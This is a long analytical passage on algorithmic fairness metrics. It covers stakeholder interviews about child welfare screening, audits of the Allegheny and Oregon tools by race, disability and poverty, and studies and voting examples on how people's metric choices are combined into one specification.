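The same figures imply that at least six of the 12 participants varied their answers about a metric from feature to feature. The 24 sets contain 120 answers, so 22 answers differed from the same person's majority answer about that metric. A set of five can contain at most two such exceptions, so at least 11 of the 24 sets were mixed. Each participant contributed only two sets, so the mixed sets came from at least six people.

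Many of the exceptions concerned age. Six participants wanted the model to be unaware of race but only two wanted it to be unaware of the victim's age, so at least four distinguished between the two features. Similarly, at least four wanted statistical parity for the victim's gender but not for age. When age is excluded, support for both metrics rises to 23 of 48 answers, or 48%.

Twelve people are too few to rule out chance. If four people changed their answers at random between race and age, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Participants also explained why age is different, and their explanations are stronger evidence than the number who changed their answers.

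### Why age was different

People who wanted the model to use the victim's age mostly said that age affects risk. S2, a social worker, thought that a child too young to talk is in more danger than one who can describe what is happening, and many others made the same point. S7, one of the two who wanted age left out of the model, preferred a focus on the type of abuse alleged.

A much larger survey suggests that this way of thinking is common. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, asked each of 2,157 online workers about the features used in one of six kinds of decision, including child protection. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each feature and whether it had properties such as being private or something a person chooses. In most cases, their views on whether a feature made decisions more accurate predicted their fairness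 ratings better than any combination of the other seven properties did. The survey supports the participants' reason for letting a model use age, but it doesn't cover which errors an auditor should compare.

P4, a parent, and S8, a social worker, also rejected statistical parity for age, but for different reasons. P4, thinking about which children are in danger, expected more high-risk predictions among younger children and saw no reason to make the rates equal. S8 was worried about who gets reported, and pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so fewer adults see them. Older children might therefore be referred more often without being abused more often.

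Some participants applied similar reasoning to gender. S7 accepted statistical parity for the victim's gender only "with an asterisk", because S7 expected more high-risk predictions for girls in cases of alleged sexual abuse. S3, a student, rejected it for the perpetrator's gender, arguing that perpetrators are more often male. S3 wanted the share of high-risk predictions in each group to match demographic data on who suffers abuse, but recognised that some groups are over-represented in those data and others under-reported. Cheng and colleagues warn that this approach could reinforce historical injustice.

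P3, a parent, thought that letting the model use race would leave room for systemic racism, but wanted the system to record race "only to report certain disparities". Lenders do something similar. Participants were about evenly split on statistical parity for race, which would require equal rates of high-risk predictions across racial groups, even though critics often cite the over-representation of Black children in foster care as evidence of bias.

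None of these differences between features is a reason to accept equalized odds for one feature and reject it for another, because a tool can satisfy it even when base rates differ. S4 and S6 both said they wanted accuracy to be high and the same across groups, a wish that applies to any feature. That wish could also explain why someone might accept equalized odds for every feature but reject unawareness and statistical parity for age.

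Equal "accuracy" is a weaker requirement than equalized odds, however. Suppose that two groups each have 100 referrals, including 20 high-risk cases. In one group, the tool finds 18 of the high-risk cases and wrongly flags 18 other referrals. In the other, it finds only 4 and wrongly flags 4. It makes 20 mistakes in each group, so it is 80% accurate in both, but its true positive rates are 90% and 20%. A participant who wanted the same accuracy for each group might accept this tool, although it falls far short of equalized odds.

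The interview diagrams also made equalized odds look easier to check than it is. They resembled a diagram in the paper that marks which children are truly at high risk, but a county's records may get this wrong. The eight people who supported equalized odds may not have supported equalizing errors measured against those records.

### Disagreements behind the same answer

S8 was the clearest about holding the same view for every feature. After rejecting equalized odds for age, S8 said they felt "similarly regardless of the identity". S8 objected to making the tool less accurate for one group just to match another, and wanted to know where it performed worse so that people could find out why. This reasoning doesn't depend on age or race, so it makes sense that S8 gave the same answer for every feature.

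Supporters of equalized odds also disagreed about whether to lower accuracy to achieve it. S5 supported it for every feature but didn't want to lower accuracy, while P3 was willing to lower accuracy for one group to match the other. A tool might find 80% of high-risk cases in one group and 70% in the other, with no way to close the gap except by missing more cases in the first group. An agency that knew only that both participants supported equalized odds would not know whether to make that change.

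When participants discussed what to do if the errors couldn't be equal, their answers started to depend on the group. S6 wanted higher accuracy for larger groups, to help as many children as possible, and for groups that suffer the most abuse. S4 saw people of colour as being at greater risk, so thought the tool should be more accurate for them than for white people. A yes or no answer on equalized odds doesn't capture these views about whom to protect first.

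Participants also understood the question differently, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. One student wanted similar rates of high-risk predictions across groups but thought somewhat different rates could also be fair, and so treated statistical parity as sufficient for fairness. P1 took the question to be whether parity is necessary, and answered no because a fair tool doesn't have to satisfy it. Others thought the question was whether someone should force the tool to satisfy the metric. P2 said no to statistical parity for every feature because balancing the rates would mean "manipulating the situation". S8 worried that the tool would be "focused on meeting a number".

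These interpretations could have changed the totals considerably. P1, P2 and S8 rejected statistical parity for all five features, and P1 and S8 also rejected equalized odds for all five. All three objected to forcing a tool to meet such a requirement, and Cheng and colleagues think the three might have supported the metrics if a tool could satisfy them without being forced to. If they had, support for statistical parity would have risen from 43.3% to 68.3%, and support for equalized odds from 66.7% to 83.3%.

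Someone who objects to all mandates will object for every feature, which also raises the measure of consistency. Without the three uniform sets of answers about statistical parity from P1, P2 and S8, the average for statistical parity and unawareness falls from 4.1 to just under 4.0 out of 5. Some of the uniformity in the study therefore reflects opposition to imposing any metric, rather than a view that every feature should have the same one.

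### Pairs of cases that differed by age or race

The paired cases were more concrete than the questions about metrics. Participants saw 14 fixed pairs and could give both cases the same label, prioritise one or decline to decide. In each of the first five pairs, the two cases differed by only one feature.

| What differed | What the 12 participants chose |
|---|---|
| Victim age | 6 prioritised the younger child, 5 treated both equally |
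| Family race | At least 10 treated both equally |
| Family race and referral history | 11 prioritised the case with more earlier referrals |
| Victim age, victim gender and number of parents | 5 prioritised the younger boy with two parents, 3 the older girl with one parent, 4 treated both equally |

The first two rows support the view that participants saw age and race differently. Half were willing to give a younger child priority on age alone, but hardly anyone would give a family priority because of its race. S6 argued that a twelve-year-old can explain what is happening better than a four-year-old, while S5 thought age alone shouldn't make a difference. When one family was white and the other African-American, S2 treated them equally because race "holds a lot of social meaning in America".

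Participants' judgements about the pairs also did not always match their views on metrics. At least 10 participants wanted the two families of different races to receive the same label, but only six wanted the model to be unaware of race. So at least four wanted the same result from a model that was allowed to use race. These views can be consistent, because a score can change without crossing the cut-off, and race might matter only in combination with other features. But an agency could not safely infer from answers about the race pair that participants wanted unawareness.

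When comparing two more complicated cases, participant S4 thought that race favoured prioritising one, while public assistance and the family's economic circumstances favoured the other, and decided by "two to one". S4 counted race as a factor here, even though most participants had ignored it when nothing else differed.

The pair that combined race with referral history raises a further problem. Almost all participants agreed that more previous referrals should mean a higher priority. But if prejudice explains part of the racial skew in calls to the Allegheny hotline, a tool that followed this judgement could still put non-white families at a disadvantage that nobody would notice by looking at one pair of cases.

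All 12 participants agreed on only one of the 14 pairs of cases. The two cases in that pair differed in the type of allegation and the perpetrator's age, and everyone prioritised the more serious allegation. Several participants found it hard to weigh many differences at once, and P1 said it would be easier if only one feature changed at a time.

Cheng and colleagues also compared participants' judgements of paired cases with their answers about metrics and found that many reasoned consistently across the two. They suggest that people brought settled ideas of fairness to the interview, but the order of the questions could also explain the consistency. Participants had just compared cases that differed only by age or race, and they may have based their answers about metrics on those comparisons. S3, for example, rejected statistical parity for age by pointing back to the earlier pair, in which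 S3 had prioritised the younger child. Participants might have answered differently if the interview had begun with the metrics, so the consistency is only modest evidence of settled views.

### People and features the interviews left out

The study covered only five features, all of which Cheng and colleagues treated as sensitive. They did not ask whether the tool's errors should be equal for different types of allegation or for families with and without earlier referrals, even though participants thought allegation type and earlier referrals should strongly affect a case's priority. Participants in the credit study by Luo and colleagues had more opportunity to tailor metrics, because they could choose from more metrics and from features the law does not protect.

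For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents who had been involved with Allegheny County's child welfare system, or any children. They found no difference between parents' and social workers' answers, but a comparison between four people and eight could easily miss one. Parents who have been through an investigation might care more about false alarms than the parents in the study did. They might therefore view equalized odds differently, because it gives no priority to false alarms over missed cases. Supervisors and administrators, who would help decide how an agency uses the tool, were also largely missing from the study.

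The 15 questions also presupposed that there would be a tool. Four of the researchers later helped run seven workshops with people affected by child welfare systems. At these workshops, described in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. A parent who thinks they should not could answer no to every question about metrics for that reason alone, and the answers would be the same for every feature.

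## How child welfare screening tools have been tested by race, disability and poverty

Most published tests of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool concern race, and their results conflict on which families the tool disadvantages. Disability, poverty and sex have received much less attention. Oregon built its own tool on Allegheny's model and corrected that tool only for race and ethnicity.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

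The tool estimates how likely a child is to be taken into foster care within two years if the county investigates the report, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, describe how they and the county developed it. They had 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child on each referral, with more than 800 variables covering demographics, earlier referrals, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation and mental health or addiction services. They trained their models on only the 46,503 records of children the county had investigated, because they could not know what investigating the others would have led to.

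The tool does not use the allegation. Before running it, a call screener gathers information, rates the child's risk and safety, and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the decision. Each score covers 5% of the estimates in the developers' data, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5% for estimated risk. In the first version, a score of 18 or more on the foster care model triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors overrode nearly one in four of these. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool affects the decision only for less serious reports.

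### Calibration and flag rates by race

Chouldechova and colleagues compared racial groups in 14,417 records kept out of training. They tested a rebuilt copy of the deployed model because they had found two mistakes that made the original test results look too good. Their main metric was calibration, which requires that children with the same score have the same chance of being removed from home, whatever their race. The rebuilt model failed this test at the top of the scale, where the county later removed about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children who scored 20. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to enter foster care as a Black child with a score of 18.

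The developers also compared error rates at a cut-off that flagged the riskiest 25% of cases. False positive and false negative rates differed considerably between groups, and the false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. They warned that narrowing any of these gaps would involve a trade-off, because removal rates differ by race and the metrics therefore conflict.

The results differ under statistical parity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of workers who had the tool with those the tool would have made alone if the county had investigated every child scoring 15 or more. The county then sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues,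 2022) repeated the comparison. The corrected investigation rates were as follows:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The original gaps were 11.3, 20 and 9 points, so the finding that workers reduced the tool's disparity still held. However, the apparent improvement since the tool's introduction shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers (51.0% versus 46.5%), but with the corrected data, workers were more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%).

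The tool appears to understate the risk of high-scoring Black children relative to white children when tested for calibration, but to flag Black children too often when tested for statistical parity. Both results can be true, but they call for opposite changes. Recalibrating the scores would raise those of some Black children or lower those of some white children, which would probably widen the racial gap in how often children are flagged. An agency therefore has to choose between these metrics for race before it can decide which way to adjust the tool.

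The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the software labelled such scores high-risk and because the resulting number of investigations was close to the actual number. They acknowledge that 15 produced the second-largest gap of the cut-offs from 10 to 20.

### How workers narrowed the gap

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors to find out why workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies and too low if they had short ones. Five caseworkers said they considered race to account for biased reporting, though others said they didn't look at it.

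The counts in the original analysis suggest a simpler explanation, that the overall gap shrank mainly because workers departed from the tool so often, in both directions, that its recommendations had limited influence. Among children whom the tool would have flagged, workers investigated about 69% of Black children and 65% of white children. Among the rest, they investigated about 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. Workers were therefore slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same recommendation, so their decisions failed conditional statistical parity, with the recommendation as the accepted factor, by about 3 and 5 points.

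Until December 2017, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores for some referrals. The analysis used the corrected scores, so some of these departures were not real disagreements. The remaining racial gaps might also reflect how far scores were above or below the cut-off, since more of the flagged Black children had scores high enough for a mandatory investigation.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), observed that after the county introduced the tool, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. According to Cheng and colleagues, an evaluation commissioned by the county and published in 2019 found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but might have widened the gap in accuracy. They caution that the county introduced the tool for all calls at once, while laws and practices were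 also changing. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, is better suited to measuring a tool's effect. There, a tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, but the sample included only 170 Black children and the estimate is imprecise.

### Scores for children and labels for households

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gerchick and colleagues examined a later version of the tool. They had the model's weights, records much like those used to train it, and three months of scores from 2021.

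The tool calculates a score for each child, but call screeners see only the highest score in the household or a label based on it. The auditors found that similar shares of Black and non-Black people received each individual score except 1 and 20. Under the county's rules for labelling households, however, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. The developers had mostly reported results for individual children, so their tests did not match how the county used the tool.

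The auditors also looked for records that could stand in for race. Some member of the household had a juvenile probation record in 27% of referrals involving Black households and in 9% of other referrals. For records of time in the county jail, the shares were 65% and 40%. The auditors retrained the model without variables for whether anyone had ever been in systems like these. A common measure of predictive performance, the chance that a child who is later removed scores higher than one who is not, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The racial gap in recommended investigations also changed little. Among referrals with five or more people, it fell by about a tenth, from 17.4 points to 15.6.

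### Disability and the Justice Department

For disability, the auditors used something close to a flip test. They found people in the county's data whose records matched on everything the model considered except whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with public behavioural health services, which treat mental illness and addiction. People with this history on their referral scored 0 to 3 points higher. A three-point increase would raise a score of 15 to 18, the score at which the county applied its high-risk label to households with a child under 16.

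This test shows that the model penalises some families for a record closely connected to disability, but not how often the tool is wrong about disabled parents. The data are poorly suited to measuring that because they cover people who used public services, so a parent who saw a private therapist would look the same as one with no diagnosis. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the tool has also used records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that is strongly correlated with disability. According to the paper, the tool's creators have said that using such information might be justified because it improves predictions. In the ACLU audit, however, retraining the model without the behavioural health data changed the performance measure by less than 0.01, which weakens this defence.

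In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department had been scrutinising Allegheny County's screening tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, though such scrutiny is not a finding of discrimination. WESA carried the story as *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Fortune's version (2023) also described a complaint to the department from Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer whose client, a father with an intellectual disability, was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

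The county did not respond to the auditors' two requests for comment before they published the audit. Its spokesman later declined to answer Youth Today's detailed questions about the federal inquiry or the audit, citing a policy of not commenting on legal matters. The county has defended the tool more generally, saying that it supports staff and does not replace them. The county also cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because the tool improved accuracy.

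### Poverty

Critics have long objected that a tool built on public records will have more information that counts against poor families. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem too, but they report their test of it only in a footnote. They analyzed poverty status and sex in a similar way to race and found "no strong indication of predictive bias". They give no figures, so readers can't tell how large the gaps were or whether calibration and error rates led to the same conclusion.

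In a document that Cheng and colleagues quote, the county states that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. This comparison resembles a flip test on benefit receipt, and it is a fair reply to the claim that benefits always raise the score. For the other 55%, however, benefits made no difference or raised the score. The comparison also doesn't address the other records that poor families tend to accumulate, such as public mental health or criminal records, which one supervisor suggested could be raising the scores of families on benefits.

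The second version of the tool, introduced in 2018, stopped using public benefits as a predictor. The ACLU auditors attribute the loss of at least some of the benefits variables to a change in data format. Losing variables for that reason is different from deliberately excluding information about poverty to make the tool fairer, an approach called unawareness. Other records could also still reveal that a family is poor.

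### Oregon's correction for race

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which the state first used in 2018, drew only on child welfare records. It gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One predicted removal within two years if the state investigated, and the other predicted a future investigation if it did not.

In *Safety at Screening Tool – Development and Execution* (2019), Oregon's Department of Human Services rejected unawareness because other data, such as the number of earlier reports, could stand in for race. It also rejected statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity (the outcome test). It chose "error rate balance" (another name for equalized odds) because it covers both false positives and false negatives. Equalized odds also had the most support among the parents and social workers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed in 2021.

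The department achieved the balance by using different cut-offs for four racial and ethnic categories, abbreviated BL, HS, NV and WA. These probably stand for Black, Hispanic, Native American, and white or Asian. For the removal model, the error rates changed as follows.

| Category | False negatives before | False negatives after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
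| BL | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| HS | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| NV | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| WA | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |

The department summarised such a table by dividing the smaller error rate by the larger for every pair of groups and each kind of error, then taking the lowest ratio. A perfectly balanced tool would score 1. The correction raised the score from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 81% to 79%.

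The method produced far fewer false alarms for children in the NV category, but false alarms for the BL category rose from 15% to 21% as missed cases fell. Someone who mainly wanted to protect Black families from needless investigations might think the method made things worse. It would also be open to legal challenge if Hellman is right that US law forbids a different cut-off for each race.

The model used age and gender as inputs, but the report contains no error rates or corrections for either. The department said it used only four score levels partly because it worried that workers who saw a finer score might apply different cut-offs to girls and boys. It apparently did not test whether the tool's errors differed by sex. The fairness analysis did not cover disability or poverty.

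Oregon dropped the tool in 2022 and replaced it with Structured Decision Making, an established screening method. Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022) reports that, according to spokesman Jake Sunderland, the tool could not be used with the state's new screening process. Officials also expected the new process to be more racially equitable, 41NBC's *Oregon dropping AI tool used in child abuse cases* reports. The decision came weeks after an Associated Press investigation of the Allegheny tool, but in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022), Sunderland denied that media coverage had caused it. He also defended the fairness correction as a way to counter bias in the data. These accounts give no evidence that the correction had failed.

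### When the agency produces the outcome

As of 2026, Allegheny County describes its tool as still in use. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older county page described the predicted outcome as future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the published models predict. The authorities decide whether to remove a child, and a child can be harmed without being removed.

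The developers had good reasons for having the tool predict removal. Removal is easy to observe, and call screeners do not decide it, so they cannot directly make the predictions come true. The county also does not show investigators the scores. But the score can still influence who is investigated, and an investigation can lead to removal. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to increase the risk, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

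Oregon's figures suggest how much this could matter. Among children with a removal score of 3, 20% entered foster care if the state investigated the report and 11% if it did not. Screeners may simply have picked out the more serious reports. But suppose the investigations caused the whole difference, and the state investigated 70% of the children with this score in one group and 50% in another. The removal rates would be

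0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 11% = 17.3% and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 11% = 15.5%.

If the state investigated one group of families more than another and removed more of its children as a result, that group would seem riskier only because of the additional investigations. A test of error rates would count the additional removals as cases that the tool was right to flag.

A future investigation is an even weaker outcome, because it requires both a new report and another decision by screeners. Caseworkers in Allegheny described separated parents who repeatedly reported each other. The Allegheny developers dropped their model that predicted new reports in 2018, whereas Oregon's second score predicted future investigations.

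These problems affect some features more than others, and they could be severe for disability. If prejudice against a disabled parent leads to a removal, a tool's prediction of that removal counts as a true positive, so equalized odds rewards the tool for predicting the prejudice. The flip test avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes. Race and poverty raise a similar concern because they affect who gets reported and whose records the county holds. There is less obvious reason to distrust the outcomes for the child's sex, although investigators might respond differently to some allegations involving girls and boys.

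Placements may happen for different reasons at different ages, even though they are recorded as the same outcome. One caseworker said that many result from conflict between parents and children, including children who refuse to go home, which presumably describes teenagers more often than infants. If so, comparing true positive rates by age would partly compare how well a tool predicts danger with how well it predicts family conflict.

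Cheng and colleagues cite a 2020 study suggesting that children with higher scores from the tool's second version also had more hospital visits for injuries. Because hospital visits are an outcome from outside the agency, this is evidence that the scores reflect more than the agency's own practices. However, injuries are a poor measure of neglect, which the tool mostly screens for.

Under the county's rules, a household cannot receive the low-risk label if any child is under seven, but none of the evaluations in the table below reports error rates by the child's age.

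| Tool | Feature | Metric | Tester | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Race | Calibration | Chouldechova and colleagues | At a score of 20, removal of 50% of Black and 30% of white children |
| Allegheny | Race | Error rates at one cut-off | Chouldechova and colleagues | Considerable differences; high false positive rate for mixed-race children |
| Allegheny | Race | Statistical parity, by child | Stapleton and colleagues | Gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone, 7.1 for workers using it |
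| Allegheny | Race | Statistical parity, by household | ACLU | High-risk label for 33% of Black and 20% of non-Black households |
| Allegheny | Disability (behavioural health records) | Flip test on matched records | ACLU | Scores 0 to 3 points higher |
| Allegheny | Poverty (public benefits) | Comparison with similar families | County | Lower scores with benefits for 45% of families |
| Allegheny | Poverty and sex | Similar analyses to those for race | Chouldechova and colleagues | "No strong indication" of bias; no figures |
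| Allegheny | Child's age | **No test reported** | – | – |
| Oregon | Race and ethnicity | Equalized odds | Oregon DHS | Balance improved from 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Oregon | Age, gender, disability and poverty | **No test reported** | – | – |

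## Turning many people's choices into one specification

Oregon's human services department chose equalized odds and corrected its tool to meet that one metric. An agency that consults the people its tool affects will get many answers, but it has to settle on one specification. That specification lists the metrics for each feature and what to do if the tool can't satisfy them all. The result can depend on how the agency asks people for their choices, as well as on how it combines their answers.

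### How the question affects the answer

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the metric closest to ordinary people's idea of fairness. They had 100 online workers judge tools for predicting crime and 100 judge tools for predicting skin cancer. In each question, a worker saw two imaginary algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and picked the more discriminatory algorithm. Software chose each new pair based on the worker's earlier answers, and after at most 20 questions it estimated which of four metrics best explained them. Statistical parity fitted the answers of 80% of workers for crime and 73% for cancer. The other three metrics, the outcome test, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, together fitted only 6% and 3%.

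The task may have favoured statistical parity. Both algorithms in a pair were equally accurate, so workers could choose parity without giving up accuracy, and they could judge it by counting predictions without checking them against the outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a version that displayed the gaps on all four metrics. Statistical parity then fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The cancer result is not a majority, although they describe it as one.

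When accuracy and equality did conflict, people's choices depended on the stakes. In a separate survey, people chose among three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, and the most equal was right for 86% of each. More people put accuracy first for skin cancer than for flu symptoms, and more did so for jail time than for bail.

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked 200 people how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. People consistently thought it fairer to split the money in proportion to the rates than to split it equally. Another 1,800 people, who were also told the applicants' race, rated the proportional split fairest too. But when one applicant's repayment rate was far higher, they rated giving that applicant all the money as fairer than an equal split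 only if that applicant was Black. A metric that treats race as irrelevant once repayment rates are known can't capture that view.

In *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) expected people to prefer whichever metric equalized the most harmful kind of error. They assigned 213 people to one of three decisions: which patients need intensive care, who may unlock a medical device by face recognition, or which online rent payments are fraudulent. Participants could tell which errors were riskier, but their preferred metrics did not differ significantly between the decisions, except within some subgroups. With about 70 people per decision, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences. Its result is compatible with the earlier finding about stakes, which concerned how much equality people would give up for accuracy, not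 which errors they wanted to equalize.

One way to make such trade-offs visible is to let people set the cut-offs themselves instead of asking them about metrics. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe an interactive tool that does this and shows people how each change affects competing definitions of fairness.

The choice of respondents matters too. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) had 837 US online workers choose between imaginary job-matching models, and sorted the workers into five clusters with different priorities among seven accuracy and fairness metrics. They warn that a minority opinion can disappear even within one group of stakeholders. Two of the metrics compared Black applicants with white ones, but the sample was 89% white and 3.1% African American (about 26 people).

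### Three teams negotiate over a credit model

Unlike these experiments, *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) required participants to agree with one another. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review and negotiate". The researchers recruited 18 people without AI expertise, aged 18 to 47, to represent those affected by credit decisions. In one-hour individual sessions, participants explored a model trained on the German credit data, using software that illustrated eight fairness metrics with individual applicants as examples. They then ranked their three favourite metrics. They chose for the system as a whole rather than separately for age, gender and foreign worker status, so the study could only produce choices that applied the same metrics to all three features.

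The table shows the three most popular metrics. A metric gets three points for each first choice, two for each second and one for each third, a scheme that Luo and colleagues suggest for breaking deadlocks. Two people ranked consistency and the flip test joint first.

| Metric | First choices | Times in top three | Points | Teams that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 | 36 | 3 of 3 |
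| Consistency | 5 | 10 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
| Flip test | 6 | 8 | 21 | 3 of 3 |

No participant ranked ordinary statistical parity first, though it matched most workers' choices in the crime and cancer experiments. Supporters of conditional statistical parity wanted to compare people with similar jobs, savings or credit histories. One participant objected that age affects employment and credit history, so comparing people within those categories could hide unfairness to young people. Thirteen participants preferred to apply group metrics to intersectional groups, and four preferred to look at one feature at a time.

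The researchers then formed three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across the teams. One person missed the session. The researchers asked each team for a unanimous decision but otherwise stayed out of the discussion.

The first team voted, dropped the least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and the flip test. Two members had already lost their first choices, equal opportunity and consistency. After going through the arguments again, the team agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to use the flip test if an applicant complained.

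In the second team, all six members explained their choices, and nobody changed their mind. A vote on a joint top three failed because the team would accept only unanimous decisions. It finally ended the deadlock by adopting conditional statistical parity, with the flip test and consistency as backups.

A few members dominated the third team's debate. One side wanted to compare people with similar qualifications, while the other wanted to remove the influence of protected features first. The second side prevailed, so the team put the flip test first and conditional statistical parity second. The team also insisted that the intersectional groups cover at least age and gender.

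In the individual rankings, seven participants placed consistency above the flip test and six did the reverse, but every team adopted the flip test and only one adopted consistency. The discussion probably explains the difference. One member of the first team argued that it would be hard to explain to people who their "neighbours" in the data were, whereas anyone can understand changing male to female.

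The teams' biggest omission was any metric that compares predictions with true outcomes. Sixteen of the 18 participants had at least one such metric in their top three, most often equalized odds or equal opportunity, but no team adopted one. Participants split their support among four of these metrics and often ranked them third, so no single one looked popular. Some participants deliberately rejected equal opportunity because it protects only people with good credit. But a model could satisfy every metric the teams adopted and still reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

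The teams could also agree more easily than a real lender could, because the model never changed. They could add metrics without seeing how much each one might reduce accuracy or whether a model could satisfy them all. Conditional statistical parity requires an accepted factor to condition on, and the agreements that Luo and colleagues report don't specify one.

### Criteria that people write themselves

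Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let people define their own criteria beyond a list of metrics. The 18 participants, who again had no AI training, first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained the same eight metrics as examples and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Participants used a prototype to choose features, define groups, combine metrics and build new formulas. If the prototype couldn't express an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot. Participants then saw how a credit model performed against their criteria. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes on average and produced 47 criteria.

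| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new formula for judging predictions | 6 | 5 |

Only one participant relied entirely on single existing metrics. Of the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric, 13 concerned features that the law does not protect. For example, one participant applied equal opportunity to jobs, comparing unskilled workers with everyone else. Whenever participants combined metrics, they required the model to pass all of them. One required it to pass both the flip test and statistical parity for gender.

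Individual participants treated some features differently from others. One wanted the model to use credit history and savings, with the most weight on credit history, and to ignore gender and age. Another wanted to exclude gender, telephone ownership and the purpose of the loan, but could understand a bank using age because some age groups are riskier. These are mostly views about which features the model may use, like the distinctions in Regulation B. Luo and colleagues do not count how many people applied different metrics to different features, so the study does not show how common feature-specific choice is.

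Criteria like these are harder to combine than choices from a list. One participant wanted to protect applicants under 25 and over 65, while another thought of discrimination as affecting people from 18 to 25, or perhaps up to 30. If a lender counted both as votes on "age", it would be adding up answers about different age groups. Even one person's criteria may need a rule for combining them. Of the thirteen participants who set such rules, eight said how many criteria had to pass, including two who required all of them, and five required only their most important criteria to pass.

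### Votes, weights and priorities

The simplest method is to adopt the most popular metric for each feature. Suppose three people choose between statistical parity and equalized odds for race, age and gender.

| | Race | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Statistical parity | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
| Second person | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
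| Third person | Equalized odds | Statistical parity | Statistical parity |
| **Majority** | **Statistical parity** | **Statistical parity** | **Statistical parity** |

Each of the three people wanted equalized odds for a different feature and statistical parity for the other two. Statistical parity therefore wins two to one on every feature, and the combined specification uses one metric throughout, which nobody chose. If asked directly, all three might well have voted against using the same metric for everything.

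The result can still be defended as a compromise because it matches each person's wishes on two of the three features, whereas adopting one person's list would match the other two people's wishes on only one feature each. But counting matches ignores why people disagreed. All three may believe that an agency should use equalized odds where its records are reliable and statistical parity elsewhere, and disagree only about which records are reliable. The vote then discards a principle that everyone accepts because of a factual dispute that a review of the records could settle.

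This kind of vote can select the same metric for every feature even when people chose different metrics for different features, so a uniform result is weak evidence that people wanted uniformity. A varied result does show that some people varied their choices, leaving ties aside, because if everyone had chosen one metric for all features, the same metric would have won each time. An agency should also look at how far each individual varied their choices, as Cheng and colleagues did in the interviews about child maltreatment.

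Voting on whole lists would avoid the problem in principle, but each list in the example would get only one vote. Eight metrics and three features give 8³ = 512 possible lists, even if each feature gets only one metric, so most lists would get no votes.

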